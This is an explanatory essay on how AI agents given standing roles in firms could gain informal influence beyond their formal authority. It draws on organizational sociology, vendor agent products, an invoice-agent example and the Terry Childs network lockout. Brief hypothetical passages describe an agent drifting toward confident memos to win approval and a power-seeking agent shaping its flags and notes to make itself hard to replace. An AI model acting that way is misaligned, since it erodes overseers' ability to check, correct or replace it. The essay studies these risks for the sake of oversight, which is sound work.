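# How AI agents employed in organizations could gain informal influence

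## What informal influence is and how AI agents are employed

Informal influence is the ability to change what an organization does without a formal right to decide it. For example, an assistant who keeps a director's calendar has no vote on strategy but affects who gets time with the director to discuss it.

Organizations have recently begun to give AI agents standing roles. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks, rather than only returning text. It becomes an AI employee when an organization gives it a standing role with its own tasks, data access and some authority to act. This definition follows *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), by Wiles, Hsu and colleagues. In the paper's survey, 23% of managers said their organizations already list AI agents on organizational or workflow charts. An AI employee often uses the same underlying technology as an agent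 that one person operates for personal use, but differs in the role the organization gives it.

An AI agent's formal role in an organization is often modest. It reads, sorts, drafts and recommends, and a person signs off. It is an open question whether such an agent could come to shape decisions far beyond its formal authority, without ever trying to take control, because people depend on the information it holds, send their work through it and stop checking what it produces.

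### Authority, influence and dependence

Formal authority is the recognized right to make or approve a decision. Real authority is effective control over what is decided, whoever holds the right. The economists Aghion and Tirole drew this distinction in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They observed that shareholders have limited control over their boards, that top executives may dominate those boards, and that executives often rubber-stamp what their divisions propose. They attributed this to differences in information and also modeled it mathematically. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she has good reason not to when he knows much more than she does and they want roughly compatible things, because she might pick something worse. A superior who oversees too many matters keeps her formal authority but has little time to learn about any of them,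 so she endorses many projects that a better-informed superior would have turned down.

Informal influence is a broader concept than real authority. A clerk whose remarks change the outcome of one close decision in twenty has some informal influence but almost no real authority.

As to where such influence comes from, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, gave an answer short enough to write as an equation:

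P(A over B) = D(B on A)

In Emerson's theory, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with B's investment in goals that A can help or hinder, and falls as those goals become available elsewhere, after accounting for the drawbacks of the alternatives. Emerson specified only the direction of these two effects and left exactly how they combine to empirical work. B's power over A likewise equals A's dependence on B, and Emerson called the difference between the two powers a power advantage.

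On this account, power is a relation between two parties, so describing someone as powerful requires saying over whom. The same AI agent could have a great deal of influence over a finance manager and none over the administrator who can switch it off. Power is also a potential that becomes visible only when one party demands something the other would rather refuse, so months of smooth cooperation reveal little about how much power one has over the other.

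Emerson wrote about people and groups, and only half of his theory applies easily to software. B's needs and alternatives are facts about B, so that half still applies when A is an AI agent. But an agent with no goals makes no demands for B to resist. Its output may still affect decisions, so informal influence has to include steering that meets no resistance, which Emerson's definition of power leaves out.

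Emerson also listed four ways to rebalance a lopsided relation. The weaker party can want less of what the stronger one offers or find other sources for it. The stronger party can come to want more from the weaker one or lose its own alternatives. The last two hardly apply if the stronger party is a program without wants. The firm can still need the agent less or protect the agent's substitutability, meaning how easily someone or something else could do the same work. He warned that people may instead change their values so that going along hurts less, which feels like a remedy but leaves the imbalance in place. For example, a manager may decide that line-by-line checking was never a good use of her time and feel more comfortable while depending on the agent as much as before.

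### How firms install an agent

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all sell agents meant to work as part of a team. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (June 23, 2026) describes an agent that joins the workplace chat service Slack as a team member. Everyone in a channel shares the same agent and can assign it a task by tagging it. The agent retains information from the channels it follows, which Anthropic describes as a source of "tacit knowledge", and can schedule tasks for itself over hours or days. If the firm turns on an "ambient" setting, the agent also posts unprompted updates and follows up on threads that have gone quiet.

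According to Anthropic's help page *What is Claude Tag?*, an owner of the firm's account sets up Claude Tag by creating the agent's identity, connecting tools and code repositories, choosing the channels and capping the spending, which depends on use rather than the number of staff. Access can be set for the whole organization, a Slack workspace or a private channel, and each level inherits permissions and memory from the one above.

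The agent works through service accounts, which are logins that belong to a program and not to a person. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) explains that permissions attach to the channel, so a member who has no access to a code repository can ask the agent to read it if the channel's profile allows that. This member relies on the agent to reach the repository. Gatekeeping, or controlling what information, people or systems others can reach, can therefore begin on the first day as a by-product of an access rule. Administrators can prevent it by limiting the profile to what the least-privileged member may see. The arrangement is still changing, and a user's public notes, *Claude Tag*, record that since September 2026 people's personal connections to other software also work for requests they make in a channel.

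Microsoft has gone furthest in copying the outward form of employment. Its management system for agents, Agent 365, became generally available on May 1, 2026, according to Microsoft. 365 Community's *Microsoft Agent 365 FAQ* lists a price of $15 per user per month and says that agents with an identity separate from any human user would stay in preview beyond that date. According to Microsoft, such an agent can have a mailbox and file storage, and it appears in the organizational chart. Microsoft also says that the agent's account has no password of its own, but administrators can add it to groups, whose permissions it then inherits. One of Microsoft's examples is a procurement agent with an assigned manager. Employees email it purchase requests, and it queries the finance systems and replies under its own name with an approval or an escalation.

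OpenAI followed on September 29 with always-on agents called dots. *Introducing dots* covers personal dots and specialist ones for organizations, which can run inside Agent 365. Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026) reports that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, carries context between ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams, and asks for approval before sensitive actions. The Japanese edition of the announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), promises that a dot learns its user's preferences, way of thinking and standard of work the longer the two work together. The sales language also draws on employment. Directions on Microsoft (2025) preserved a since-unpublished message in which Microsoft called its agents "autonomous, enterprise-grade virtual colleagues".

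In some respects a firm has more control over these agents than over any human employee. Anthropic's administrators can read, edit and delete the agent's memory, and they have a log of its scheduled tasks and network calls. They can also revoke its identity, which ends its access everywhere that identity was in use. Competition between vendors helps too. In August, *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026) described Slack Code, a product that puts coding agents from several vendors into shared channels, where a team can watch one work and switch to another.

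Other features make firms more dependent on the agent. Anthropic found in its own offices that the agent's value compounds with access, because each connected system makes the others more useful. It writes that the teams that get the most from the agent grant generous access from the start, though the same article advises starting in a few channels, reading the audit trail and extending access one grant at a time. By Emerson's rule, whatever makes the agent more useful also increases the firm's need for it. The firm has the formal authority to switch the agent off, but how freely it can use that authority depends on how much work would stop along with the agent.

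One objection to attributing influence to an agent is that the influence belongs to the people who configure it. In *When Execution Is No Longer Human*, Dong (2026) argues that whoever sets an agent's instructions, tools, memory rules and escalation thresholds holds a power of their own, which Dong calls architectural. In his example, a drug company's shared research agent helps decide which compounds advance. Its configuration determines whether it favors novelty or caution, so the people who configure it shape the company's research portfolio, whatever their rank. The objection is right about every setting that somebody chose, but it applies less well to what nobody chose, such as the particular mix of facts in an agent's memory after a year in a busy channel.

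### An accounts-payable agent

Wiles and colleagues give the example of an imaginary AI employee, Heath Ledger, which handles incoming bills in a mid-sized firm's finance department. It has a job title, a job description and monthly performance reviews, and staff reach it through a shared inbox or chat thread. When an invoice arrives, the agent extracts the vendor's name, the amount and the due date. It matches the invoice to a purchase order and drafts a short approval memo that lists any discrepancies, such as a missing order number, a mismatched price or an unusual quantity. For routine cases, it adds supporting links and a recommendation to approve, reject or hold. On its own, it can route the file to the right budget owner, ask the submitter for missing documents and schedule the invoice for the next payment run, but it cannot release a payment until a human manager signs.

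If the agent also had persistent memory, as commercial agents do, it could influence what the firm pays, and to whom, at three points, even if its rights stayed the same.

An AI agent that checks invoices can gain informal influence through its choice of which ones to flag. Suppose 400 arrive in a week and the agent marks 12 as doubtful. A busy manager reads the 12 and signs the rest as a batch. By treating a price 3% above the order as either a mismatch or rounding, the agent determines which bills a person reads and which vendors wait for their money. A small supplier whose invoices are repeatedly put on hold may stop bidding for the firm's work.

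An AI agent that writes memos for a manager can influence decisions through option-setting, which means choosing which alternatives a decision-maker sees and how they are described. For example, the agent could describe the same invoice as "Price 4% above order; vendor cites fuel surcharge" or "third overcharge by this vendor since March". Both may be accurate, but they invite different decisions. If the memo lists only approve, reject and hold as options, the manager may not think of paying the undisputed part and querying the rest.

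Some information is held only in the agent's memory. Over a year, the agent may have recorded that one vendor's odd quantities come from split deliveries, or that a controller who has since left agreed to an exception for another vendor. Once the people who knew these things have left, the manager cannot judge the invoices without relying on what the agent has recorded. She has fewer alternatives to the agent, so by Emerson's rule she depends on it more. An administrator could read the memory, but would have to know which of its many entries bears on the invoice in question.

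The agent exerts all of this influence through decisions that the manager signs. The strength of the influence depends on her reliance, meaning the share of decisions in which she follows the agent without forming her own judgment. If she checks every invoice against its order, the agent's flags and phrasing won't matter much.

### Three ways influence could arise

The agent in this example need not be seeking anything, because this kind of influence comes from the habits people form around it. They copy it in by default, new staff learn to ask it first, and people stop checking its work because they so seldom find a problem. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, their review of the field, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) note that delegation and organizational rules can give a machine's outputs authority even where the system has no humanlike understanding of its role.

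Training could also produce informal influence. Developers train language models partly on human judgments of their answers, and some products keep adapting to feedback after a firm installs them. Suppose managers approve brief, confident memos faster than long, doubtful ones. An agent tuned to win approval would drift toward brief, confident memos, even about invoices that deserve doubt, and managers would lose the cue that might have made them check. The agent would need no goal beyond approval for this to happen.

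Or an agent might want influence because it would serve some further goal. Such an agent could choose what to flag, how to phrase its messages and what to write in its notes to itself to make itself hard to replace.

A manager may be unable to tell whether an agent's influence over her comes from habit, from training the agent to win approval, or from the agent seeking power, since in each case she signs more and reads less. But these causes need different remedies. A new reviewer might undo the effect of habit, but would be just as open to a memo from an agent trained to please. Habit and approval training also involve no explicit grab for power, so a safeguard that watches for agents requesting new permissions or evading blocks would miss both. Because neither requires assuming that the agent has hidden goals, they are the main subject in the study of informal influence, and power-seeking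 agents are a smaller and more disputed part of it.

No single body of research covers the whole question. Findings about people who gained power without rank are old and fairly rich, but those people had careers to consider and memories that no administrator could edit. Findings about agents are new and partial. Yasseri and colleagues point out that different methods answer different questions. Experiments can isolate causes, surveys capture what people believe, and usage records and field studies show behavior in natural settings. A short experiment can establish that a label on a document changes how many errors managers catch in it, but not how that effect would change over a year of routine work. A usage log may show approvals getting faster without showing whether people have stopped thinking or have correctly learned that the agent is usually right. It is therefore easiest to judge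 each kind of evidence separately, starting with the human cases and asking whether each mechanism requires the subordinate to be a person.

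## Studies of workers who held power without rank

The fullest account of power without rank comes from the factories of the French state tobacco monopoly, where the workers who repaired the machines had unexpected power. The sociologist Michel Crozier (1964) used these factories to explain how low-ranking employees of a tightly regulated organization can end up with a decisive say in important matters. His account appears in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of his book *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon*, which calls the company the Industrial Monopoly. *Michel Crozier* (Musselin, 2024) reports that he surveyed the factories from 1956 and that senior managers strongly disapproved of his final report.

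### Maintenance workers in the tobacco monopoly

*Les ateliers du monopole industriel*, a French teaching case based on Crozier's survey, describes how the monopoly ran its thirty plants. A director and a deputy director headed each plant. Both were engineers from an elite state school, and the deputies, usually aged 25 to 40, worked at several plants before becoming directors. A technical engineer looked after equipment and repairs. His status barred him from becoming a director, and he often spent nearly his whole career at one plant, so he had usually been there longer than any other executive.

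On the shop floor, supervisors kept the production accounts, handled supplies and moved workers between posts. The monopoly had long recruited them from among retired army sergeants. Each workshop had 60 to 120 production workers, mostly women, hired from groups with a claim to reserved state jobs, such as war widows and orphans. Some ran the machines, and others collected and carried the output. Each workshop also had about a dozen maintenance workers, skilled men who had passed a difficult trade test. Each man alone set, serviced and repaired three machines. He reported to the technical engineer, so the workshop supervisor had no authority over him. Nobody could move between these groups, and everyone had complete job security.

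Rules covered nearly everything else. Output norms and bonuses set the pace of work. When a post fell vacant, it went to the most senior volunteer, and if nobody volunteered, the most junior person in the workshop had to take it. Union officials often appealed supervisors' decisions to the deputy director. A supervisor in this position has little to offer his workers or threaten them with. As Crozier put it, superiors who cannot treat one subordinate differently from another lose their power over all of them, and their role shrinks to enforcing the rules.

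No rule could stop a machine from breaking down, however, and the operator suffered when it did. If the breakdown lasted less than an hour and a half, she had to work harder afterward to make up the lost output. If it lasted longer, the plant sent her to an annex for duller and worse-paid work, or moved her to another machine by seniority. How long she waited depended largely on one maintenance worker, and neither she nor her supervisor could do his job or judge how well he did it.

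Crozier generalized from this that where nearly everything is predictable, whoever controls one of the few remaining sources of uncertainty has power over the people it affects, and that this power is greater the fewer such sources there are. An organization can therefore give its experts more power by regulating everyone else more closely, as long as nobody can reduce the experts' own work to rules.

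The maintenance workers in Crozier's *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* kept others from learning how to set the machines. The book's fieldwork chapters describe how blueprints and written instructions for the settings had disappeared from the plants. Maintenance workers learned the settings from one another and did not explain them to outsiders, and an operator who tinkered with her own machine broke one of the firmest taboos of the workshop. Crozier wrote that the maintenance workers' privileges came "from the impossibility of introducing a rule". *Power and Uncertainty* (Williams, 1965), a thesis on a hospital emergency ward that reviews this literature, explains that once someone turns a group's tricks of the trade into a procedure, less skilled people can follow it and the group loses its bargaining position.

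Survey answers in *Les ateliers du monopole industriel* suggest how this power felt to those under it. Only 33% of the production workers said that maintenance workers did what they could to repair machines quickly, and 45% said that maintenance workers did not have enough to do. The maintenance workers regarded the production workers as their subordinates and often intervened in their work, although the formal hierarchy gave them no right to do so. They also held the leading posts in the two unions, to which 75% of the production workers paid dues. An operator with a grievance about a slow repair would therefore have had to take it to the repairman's colleagues.

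Maintenance workers and supervisors were in open conflict. Nearly half of the maintenance workers called the supervisors incompetent. The supervisors were more cautious. A third of them called the maintenance workers incompetent, and another third would not answer. Only 17% of the supervisors said that maintenance workers got in the way of their authority over the production workers, and the rest refused to answer or said things like "it depends". The supervisors who had resigned themselves to their role were the most satisfied with it. Emerson warned about this kind of adjustment, in which the weaker party feels better but the imbalance remains.

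Such answers are also a reason to be careful about asking people how much they depend on someone. Among the production workers, 84% said things went well between them and their own maintenance worker, but only 52% said the same of their colleagues. The machine operators, who dealt with him directly, complained less about slow repairs than the workers who collected the output and rarely needed him. People who need a maintenance worker's goodwill may speak well of him for that reason, or they may know him better and judge him more fairly. The survey data don't show which explanation is right.

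The maintenance workers did not press their advantage as far as they could have. Williams lists four reasons from Crozier's book. First, they had to share a workshop with the other groups for years, and openly exploiting those groups would have made that intolerable. Second, their privileges depended on an arrangement that the other groups could have upset if pushed too hard. Third, everyone in the plant had much the same idea of a fair day's work and could hold the maintenance workers to it. Fourth, demanding too much would have given management a strong motive to find a rule that made the maintenance workers less necessary.

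The maintenance workers' power was also limited to what happened around the machines, while seniority rules still determined who worked where. They used their power mainly to keep things as they were, and Crozier described them as staunch conservatives who opposed anyone likely to change the system.

How far the case generalizes is uncertain. The intensive research covered three plants near Paris, although a quicker survey of two-thirds of the monopoly's plants found smaller differences between plants than the researchers had expected. Crozier warned that his data were specifically French. In a factory where managers could promote, dismiss or reward people as they saw fit, a supervisor would have had power of his own to counter the repairman's.

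The dozen mechanics may have gained their power without plotting to. Musselin cautions against reading plots into Crozier's work in general. The "strategies" Crozier attributed to people were his own reconstructions of why their behavior made sense. People were rarely conscious of these strategies and mostly adapted to their situation as they went along.

### Secretaries, attendants and prisoners

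The maintenance workers had a scarce technical skill, but in *Sources of Power of Lower Participants in Complex Organizations*, David Mechanic (1962) considered people who often have none, including secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates. He argued that their power came from access to and control over people, information and "instrumentalities", meaning equipment, money and other resources. For example, a department secretary may decide who meets with the chair, know which requests the dean's office turns down, and order the supplies.

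Mechanic then listed what increases such power. Some factors are personal: commitment, effort, interest, skill, attractiveness and willingness to use power. Others are structural, such as how long a person has been in the organization, how central their position is and how hard they would be to replace. He also considered coalitions and whether people regard the power as legitimate. Williams points out that Mechanic's propositions all involve dependence, so the list can be read as a catalog of the ways Emerson's rule applies in an office or on a ward.

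Effort and interest are less obvious sources of power than knowledge. Workers gain this power by taking on tasks their superiors would rather not do. A professor who finds timetables tedious, for example, leaves them to the secretary, who then decides who teaches at eight in the morning. The professor could take back that decision at any time by doing the timetables.

Long-serving workers can gain influence because knowledge of how a place runs builds up slowly. The Socialist Health Association's *Chapter IV Why Has So Little Changed?* reports that on the long-stay wards of British hospitals, where doctors rarely appeared, the knowledge of long-serving staff carried more weight than a trainee's own judgment or the theories of the training school. These staff passed on the belief, among others, that patients would not notice dirty clothes or missing buttons, so the authority that comes with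 long service does not depend on being right.

Mechanic drew on Thomas Scheff's *Control over Policy by Attendants in a Mental Hospital* (1961). The leaders of a state mental hospital tried to reform the wards, and the attendants, who ranked near the bottom of the staff, successfully resisted. The ward doctors stayed only a short time and had a lot of administrative work, which interested them little. Under an unspoken agreement, the attendants took on some of the doctors' duties and shielded them from the many patients who wanted their attention. In return, the doctors gave the attendants more say over what happened to the patients.

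When a doctor did not keep to this bargain, the attendants soon stopped telling him what he needed to know and keeping the patients away from him. He had trouble getting through his paperwork or even leaving the ward gracefully. Much of this involved no disobedience, because the work the attendants stopped doing was officially the doctor's.

Gatekeeping was central to the attendants' position. The Socialist Health Association's *Chapter III Chronic Patients and Institutions* notes that Scheff and an earlier researcher, Belknap, both found that attendants decided who saw the doctor. In Belknap's hospital, they also decided who was given drugs, secluded, transferred or discharged. The doctor kept formal authority over these decisions, but he exercised it on the patients the attendants chose to send him.

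Belknap's hospital also had high turnover among attendants, yet attendants and patients kept passing on the same ward culture. This complicates Mechanic's point about replacement. A hospital could easily replace any single attendant, but the newcomer took the same place between patients and doctor and learned the job from those already there. At least part of the power seems to have belonged to the position rather than the person holding it.

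Williams found a milder arrangement in the emergency ward he observed. The head nurse assigned arriving patients to rooms and made sure a physician examined them. Many of the physicians were general practitioners who covered only one or two shifts a month, and they relied on other staff for most of what they knew about the state of the ward. Only physicians could diagnose and treat patients, but the head nurse was well placed to influence whom they treated next.

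Williams also distinguished between unpredictable events, such as how many patients will arrive in the next hour, and people whose cooperation nobody can count on. The tobacco monopoly's maintenance workers benefited from both, because machines broke down unpredictably and the man who could repair them might or might not hurry. Scheff's attendants relied more on uncertain cooperation, since the doctor could never be sure that they would keep doing him favors.

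### Attempts to measure such power

A researcher who studies one striking case can describe how power without rank works there, but can't tell which conditions matter most. From the 1970s on, several research groups compared many departments or employees to find out.

*A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power* (Hickson, Hinings and colleagues, 1971) turned Crozier's idea into a theory about departments. It predicts that a department has more power the better it copes with uncertainty on behalf of others, the harder it is to replace and the more central it is to the flow of work. Centrality combines pervasiveness, meaning how many others a department's work connects with, and immediacy, meaning how quickly and severely the organization's output would suffer if the department stopped. Hickson and colleagues also corrected a common misreading of Crozier by arguing that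 power comes from coping with uncertainty, not from merely facing it. A sales department in a turbulent market, for example, gains power only if it brings in steady orders, so that other departments can plan as if the market were calm.

Hinings, Hickson and colleagues tested the theory in *Structural Conditions of Intraorganizational Power* (1974). They used interviews and questionnaires to measure power and its supposed causes in the engineering, marketing, production and accounting departments of seven breweries. Coping with uncertainty was the best single predictor of a department's power, followed by immediacy, difficulty of substitution and pervasiveness. Because the study covered only 28 departments in one industry, the order of the last three is not very reliable. The result for coping with uncertainty is more useful because it agrees with what Crozier saw in a very different kind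 of company.

In *Being in the Right Place* (1984), Daniel Brass mapped the networks of work, communication and friendship among 140 nonsupervisory employees of a newspaper publisher. He compared each person's position in these networks with how influential supervisors and coworkers considered that person to be. Position was strongly related to perceived influence and to who later became a supervisor. Being difficult for others to bypass helped, as did having links to the company's most influential group. Contacts beyond those required for their work were particularly important for employees in the technical core of the business.

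David Krackhardt (1990), in *Assessing the Political Landscape*, examined whether knowing the network is a source of power in itself. Employees at a 36-person firm reported whom they went to for advice and whom they thought everyone else went to. Krackhardt compared each person's picture of the advice network with the network built from people's reports about themselves. Employees with more accurate pictures had a greater reputation for power, even after he controlled for their rank and their own position in the network. Accurate knowledge of who was friends with whom made no such difference.

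These studies share two weaknesses. First, power may cause the conditions that the studies say produce it, since people seek out colleagues who already have influence, and influential people hear more about who asks whom. Second, the researchers measured power largely by asking people who was powerful. This method is better at identifying a forceful engineer whom everyone has seen win an argument than someone who quietly decides what others get to see. The evasiveness of the tobacco monopoly's supervisors suggests that even people who know about such influence may not admit it.

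A more direct test is to remove the influential party and see which changes reverse. *The Bases of Social Power* (French and Raven, 1959) defines dependence this way. In its example, a supervisor orders three employees to raise their output from 100 pieces a day to 115, then leaves for a week. One employee drops back to 100, so that increase depended entirely on the supervisor. The other two drop only to 110, so only 5 of the 15 extra pieces each made depended on the supervisor. Few organizations would remove an engineer or a head nurse for a week to run this test, but they could remove an AI agent far more easily.

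### Which conditions hold for an AI agent

Control over information can give AI agents power much as it did for workers. The invoice agent's notes on its vendors are like a maintenance worker's knowledge of why one machine needed an odd setting. But the maintenance workers had to keep their knowledge secret for it to give them power, while an agent doesn't have to hide anything. The written instructions may still be missing because nobody in the finance department bothers to write down an exception that the agent already handles.

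Expertise can also give an agent power, perhaps too easily. French and Raven based expert power on the belief that someone has special knowledge, so a manager who thinks the agent knows the vendors better than she does will tend to defer to it, whether or not she is right. In the tobacco plants, people could roughly check such beliefs by seeing whether a machine ran after a repair. But no one may ever notice that an agent wrongly recommended paying an invoice, so the agent can keep a reputation for expertise it no longer has.

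Whether an agent has access to persons depends on where the firm puts it. If suppliers and staff can reach the budget owner only through the agent's inbox, the agent is in the same position as the attendants in Scheff's study, but not if they can also write to her directly. The same applies to access to equipment and resources. Brass's results suggest that whether people can bypass the agent matters as much as the agent's own connections, because the influential people were those whom others could not easily avoid.

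An agent can be more central than any employee in one respect. A clerk works in one department, but a single agent with a shared memory can serve purchasing, legal and finance at once. This gives it high pervasiveness, in the brewery study's terms. Its immediacy depends on how close a deadline is. Williams observes that people who can hold up a piece of work gain power as its deadline approaches, because the alternatives to giving in lose their value. An agent makes no threats, but the people who rely on it also have worse alternatives near a deadline. A finance manager who might question the agent's list of doubtful invoices on the tenth of the month is much less able to do so an hour before the payment run.

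An agent that reads many of a firm's chat channels could also accurately map who asks whom for advice. The employees in Krackhardt's study could use such a map to decide whom to win over. An agent with no aims of its own would not use it that way. But when a new employee asks who knows about customs duties, the agent directs them to one colleague rather than another, and after a few hundred such answers, it will have helped decide who counts as the firm's expert.

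Effort and interest carry over in effect, even if the agent has no interest in anything, because Mechanic's mechanism needs only a superior who would rather not do a task and someone else who will. Agents are well suited to this, since they don't tire of routine work such as timetables. They also lack a limit that applies to humans, who feel the responsibility when they take on more decisions and begin to think they deserve a better position. *Control in Organizations* (Tannenbaum, 1962) describes an experiment in which a large company gave about two hundred clerks more say over matters such as work assignments and vacation schedules. On average, the clerks became more satisfied with the company and their supervisors, but less satisfied with what they had accomplished by the end of the day and with their own level in the company. Scheff's attendants, too, wanted something in return for doing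 the doctor's work. Such a demand forces a superior to notice how much she has handed over, but an agent asks for nothing, so its superior may never have occasion to notice.

The superior may not feel any loss of control either. Tannenbaum argued that the total amount of control in an organization is not fixed, so one group can gain influence without another losing any. A manager who gets through twice as many invoices with an agent's help has good reason to feel more in charge of the firm's spending, even though she may be following the agent's recommendation on most of them.

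An agent can easily stay in its post longer than the people around it. The deputy directors of the tobacco monopoly and Scheff's ward doctors moved on after a few years, while the people below them stayed. A firm whose managers change jobs every two or three years, but whose agent keeps its memory, would be in much the same situation. The British wards show the risk in this. If the agent's memory preserves an exception agreed with a supplier in the first year, the agent may go on applying it after the reason for it has gone, and a new manager who finds it will probably assume that someone had a reason. Unlike a hospital with a ward sister, though, the firm can erase the agent's memory whenever it likes.

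We shouldn't assume that AI agents have the ambitions, careers and coalitions that human workers have. People generally want more control than they have. In surveys of several thousand workers that Tannenbaum reports, workers in 98% of the organizations felt that workers as a group had less control than they should. The tobacco monopoly's maintenance workers defended their position through the unions they led, and the employees in Brass's study could use good connections to win promotions. An AI agent that checks invoices has no prospect of promotion and no union post.

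Without such motives, an agent loses much of what made the maintenance workers powerful. In Williams's terms, it still copes with unpredictable events for other people, but its cooperation is not in doubt as a resentful mechanic's is. It may fail, but it does not slow down to punish anyone, so a manager need not flatter it or fear its displeasure. Scheff's attendants could defeat a reform because they could punish a doctor who supported it, and an agent without aims would have no reason to do so.

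Scholars disagreed about whether unintended influence counts as power. Tannenbaum counted only intentional effects as control, so by his definition an agent without intentions controls nothing. French and Raven did not require intent. In their example, a policeman standing on a corner influences a speeding driver even if he does nothing. The broader definition is more useful for a firm that wants to know who is shaping its decisions, because a payment to the wrong supplier is just as wrong if nobody intended it.

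Because an agent lacks these motives, it also lacks most of what held the maintenance workers back. They had to live with the people they kept waiting, and they shared those people's idea of a fair day's work. They also had reason to fear that management would make them unnecessary if they went too far. An agent has no such concerns unless its developers or the firm build in a substitute. Of the four restraints Crozier lists, only management's ability to reorganize the work clearly still applies. Managers will use it only if they notice a reason to, which was easier with the maintenance workers because their rudeness to supervisors made their power hard to overlook.

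The maintenance workers had privileges to protect, and the attendants had their say over the patients, so these studies cannot show how much power people would have had with nothing to defend. Nobody has observed a repairman who did not care whether the operators learned to fix their own machines. Musselin's point that people seldom plan their strategies makes the workers somewhat more comparable to AI agents, since it means that informal power does not require scheming. But the maintenance workers still drifted toward arrangements that suited them, and an agent may not prefer any arrangement over another. An agent trained to win approval would be an intermediate case. The human studies therefore support the claim that a position can make people depend on whoever fills it, but they are weak evidence about how far that dependence would grow if the holder never tried to increase it.

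One of Crozier's findings concerns the organization more than the worker, so it applies to agents with little adjustment. He described a vicious circle in which an over-regulated organization responds to each failure by adding rules and moving decisions further up, to people with no firsthand knowledge of the problem. Suppose a firm discovers that its invoice agent let a bad payment through, and responds by requiring a vice president's signature on every invoice above a certain amount. The vice president has never dealt with these vendors and has perhaps a minute for each file. She is more likely to rely on the agent's memo than the manager who used to approve the invoices, so the new rule may reduce the firm's actual control over payments even though it adds a formal check.

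Substitutability seems to be the condition that separates agents from people most sharply, and it can either weaken or strengthen an agent's position. The tobacco monopoly could not dismiss its maintenance workers, and training others would have taken years. A firm can replace the model behind an agent in an afternoon, and several vendors compete to supply the next one. An agent considered only as a model is therefore among the easiest workers to replace.

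But a firm that replaces the model usually keeps the rest of the arrangement, as Belknap's hospital did when it hired new attendants. The new model takes over the same inbox, permissions and accumulated notes, and staff go on sending it the same questions. The change is therefore painless, but it does little to reduce the firm's dependence. If the firm also discards the notes, it removes the old agent's recorded errors but loses anything that only those notes explained. Either way, it loses any steps that the old agent carried out and nobody wrote down. The closest equivalent to returning the blueprints to the tobacco plants would be to keep those records and procedures outside the agent, in a form that people can use, and occasionally have someone process a batch of invoices from them.

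## Case reports from computer networks and open-source software

Crozier's maintenance workers already had their power when he surveyed the tobacco plants, so his study shows little about how they acquired it. Records from two later cases trace the process by date. One set comes from a criminal case over San Francisco's computer network, and the other from the public mailing list of a small free software project.

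### Terry Childs and San Francisco's network

For 12 days in July 2008, the City of San Francisco could not make changes to its computer network because Terry Childs, the only engineer who knew the passwords, would not hand them over. A jury later convicted him of a computer crime. The California Court of Appeal upheld the verdict in *P. v. Childs* (2013), which sets out the history in detail.

Childs became the principal network engineer of the city's telecommunications department in 2003. Two years later, the department assigned him to build FiberWAN, a fiber-optic network that would carry email, databases and internet access for most city departments. He had lobbied to do the work himself rather than leave it to Cisco, whose devices the network used. At first, all the network engineers could see the configurations (the instructions that make the devices work), and his assistant, Glacier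 Ybanez, knew the administrative password.

Ybanez then spent many months on another assignment. When he returned in the spring of 2007, the old password no longer worked and the backup configurations were gone from the server that other engineers could access. Childs later testified that his manager, Herbert Tong, had told him to remove the backups from that server so that unskilled people could not alter them. Childs would not give Ybanez the new password because he feared it would reach management, and Ybanez confirmed that he would pass it on if asked. From then on, only Childs could administer the network.

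Tong found out in May 2007, when a department had trouble reaching a state database while Childs was away and Ybanez could not get in to help. Tong understood that the network had a single point of failure. But he was under pressure to finish the network, Childs was working hard on it, and Tong feared that a confrontation would make Childs work less. He hoped the job would be done in six to nine months and he could then move Childs to something else. He also thought a new administrator could use the devices' password-recovery feature if necessary. Before going away for long periods, Childs gave Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. Tong returned it unopened to prove that he had not used them, so he never learned whether they worked.

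Managers also approved a step that made Childs harder to replace. After a power failure erased one agency's configurations in December 2007, Childs proposed disabling password recovery on its equipment for security reasons, and Tong and the agency's security officer agreed. Childs soon did the same on the equivalent devices across the city. On the core devices, where he could not disable the feature, he arranged the storage so that a recovery attempt would wipe the configurations. Tong did not know that his fallback no longer worked.

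By February 2008, Tong wanted the access back. He told Childs to share it with Ybanez and then with Tong himself, but Childs refused both times. Richard Robinson, the department's chief operating officer, did not learn that Childs had sole control until after June 20, when Childs clashed with a new security manager who was taking an inventory of the equipment. By then, Childs had been the only administrator for more than a year.

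On July 9, Robinson told Childs that he was being reassigned and asked for the passwords. Childs falsely said he no longer had access, then gave passwords that did not work. The department put him on leave, and police arrested him on July 12. Consultants and staff failed to get in. On July 21, Childs gave the passwords to Mayor Gavin Newsom. CRN's *San Francisco Prosecutor Exposes City Passwords* described their meeting as a secretly arranged one in jail.

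The network ran without an outage throughout the lockout, so employees in the more than 65 connected departments would have noticed nothing. But the city could not diagnose faults or change settings. It postponed connecting two more departments and put off maintenance on a data center's power supply because a loss of power might have erased the configurations. The lockout was in effect an unplanned absence test, showing that the city could run the network from day to day without Childs but could not change it.

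Once the city had the passwords, it turned the network into a team project within days and put a backup of the configurations on a shared server. This suggests that the city had depended more on the access Childs withheld than on his rare skill. Regaining control still cost the city $646,000 in consultants' fees and $220,000 in staff time.

Childs said he had been protecting the network from managers who were careless about security. The court record gives reasons to doubt this, since he had not mentioned security when he refused to hand over the passwords, and he had filed the network's confidential design with the Library of Congress to copyright it. But he may have been right about the carelessness. CIO's *Sorting out the facts in the Terry Childs case* reports that prosecutors put remote-access passwords into public court papers. The department then changed them all and locked everyone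 out of remote access, the first network failure since the arrest.

The trial court sentenced Childs to four years in prison and ordered him to pay $1,485,791. On appeal, he argued that the law was aimed at outside hackers and that his quarrel with the city was an employment matter. The appeal judges held that the law also covers an employee who uses authorized access to shut out other lawful users, and that its exception for employees protects only acts reasonably necessary to their work. They counted the city's inability to administer its network as a denial of service, even though nobody's connection had failed. According to Courthouse News, Childs conceded that he might owe $380,000 for the lockout itself but unsuccessfully disputed the $1.1 million that the city spent afterward on security.

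### Jia Tan and XZ Utils

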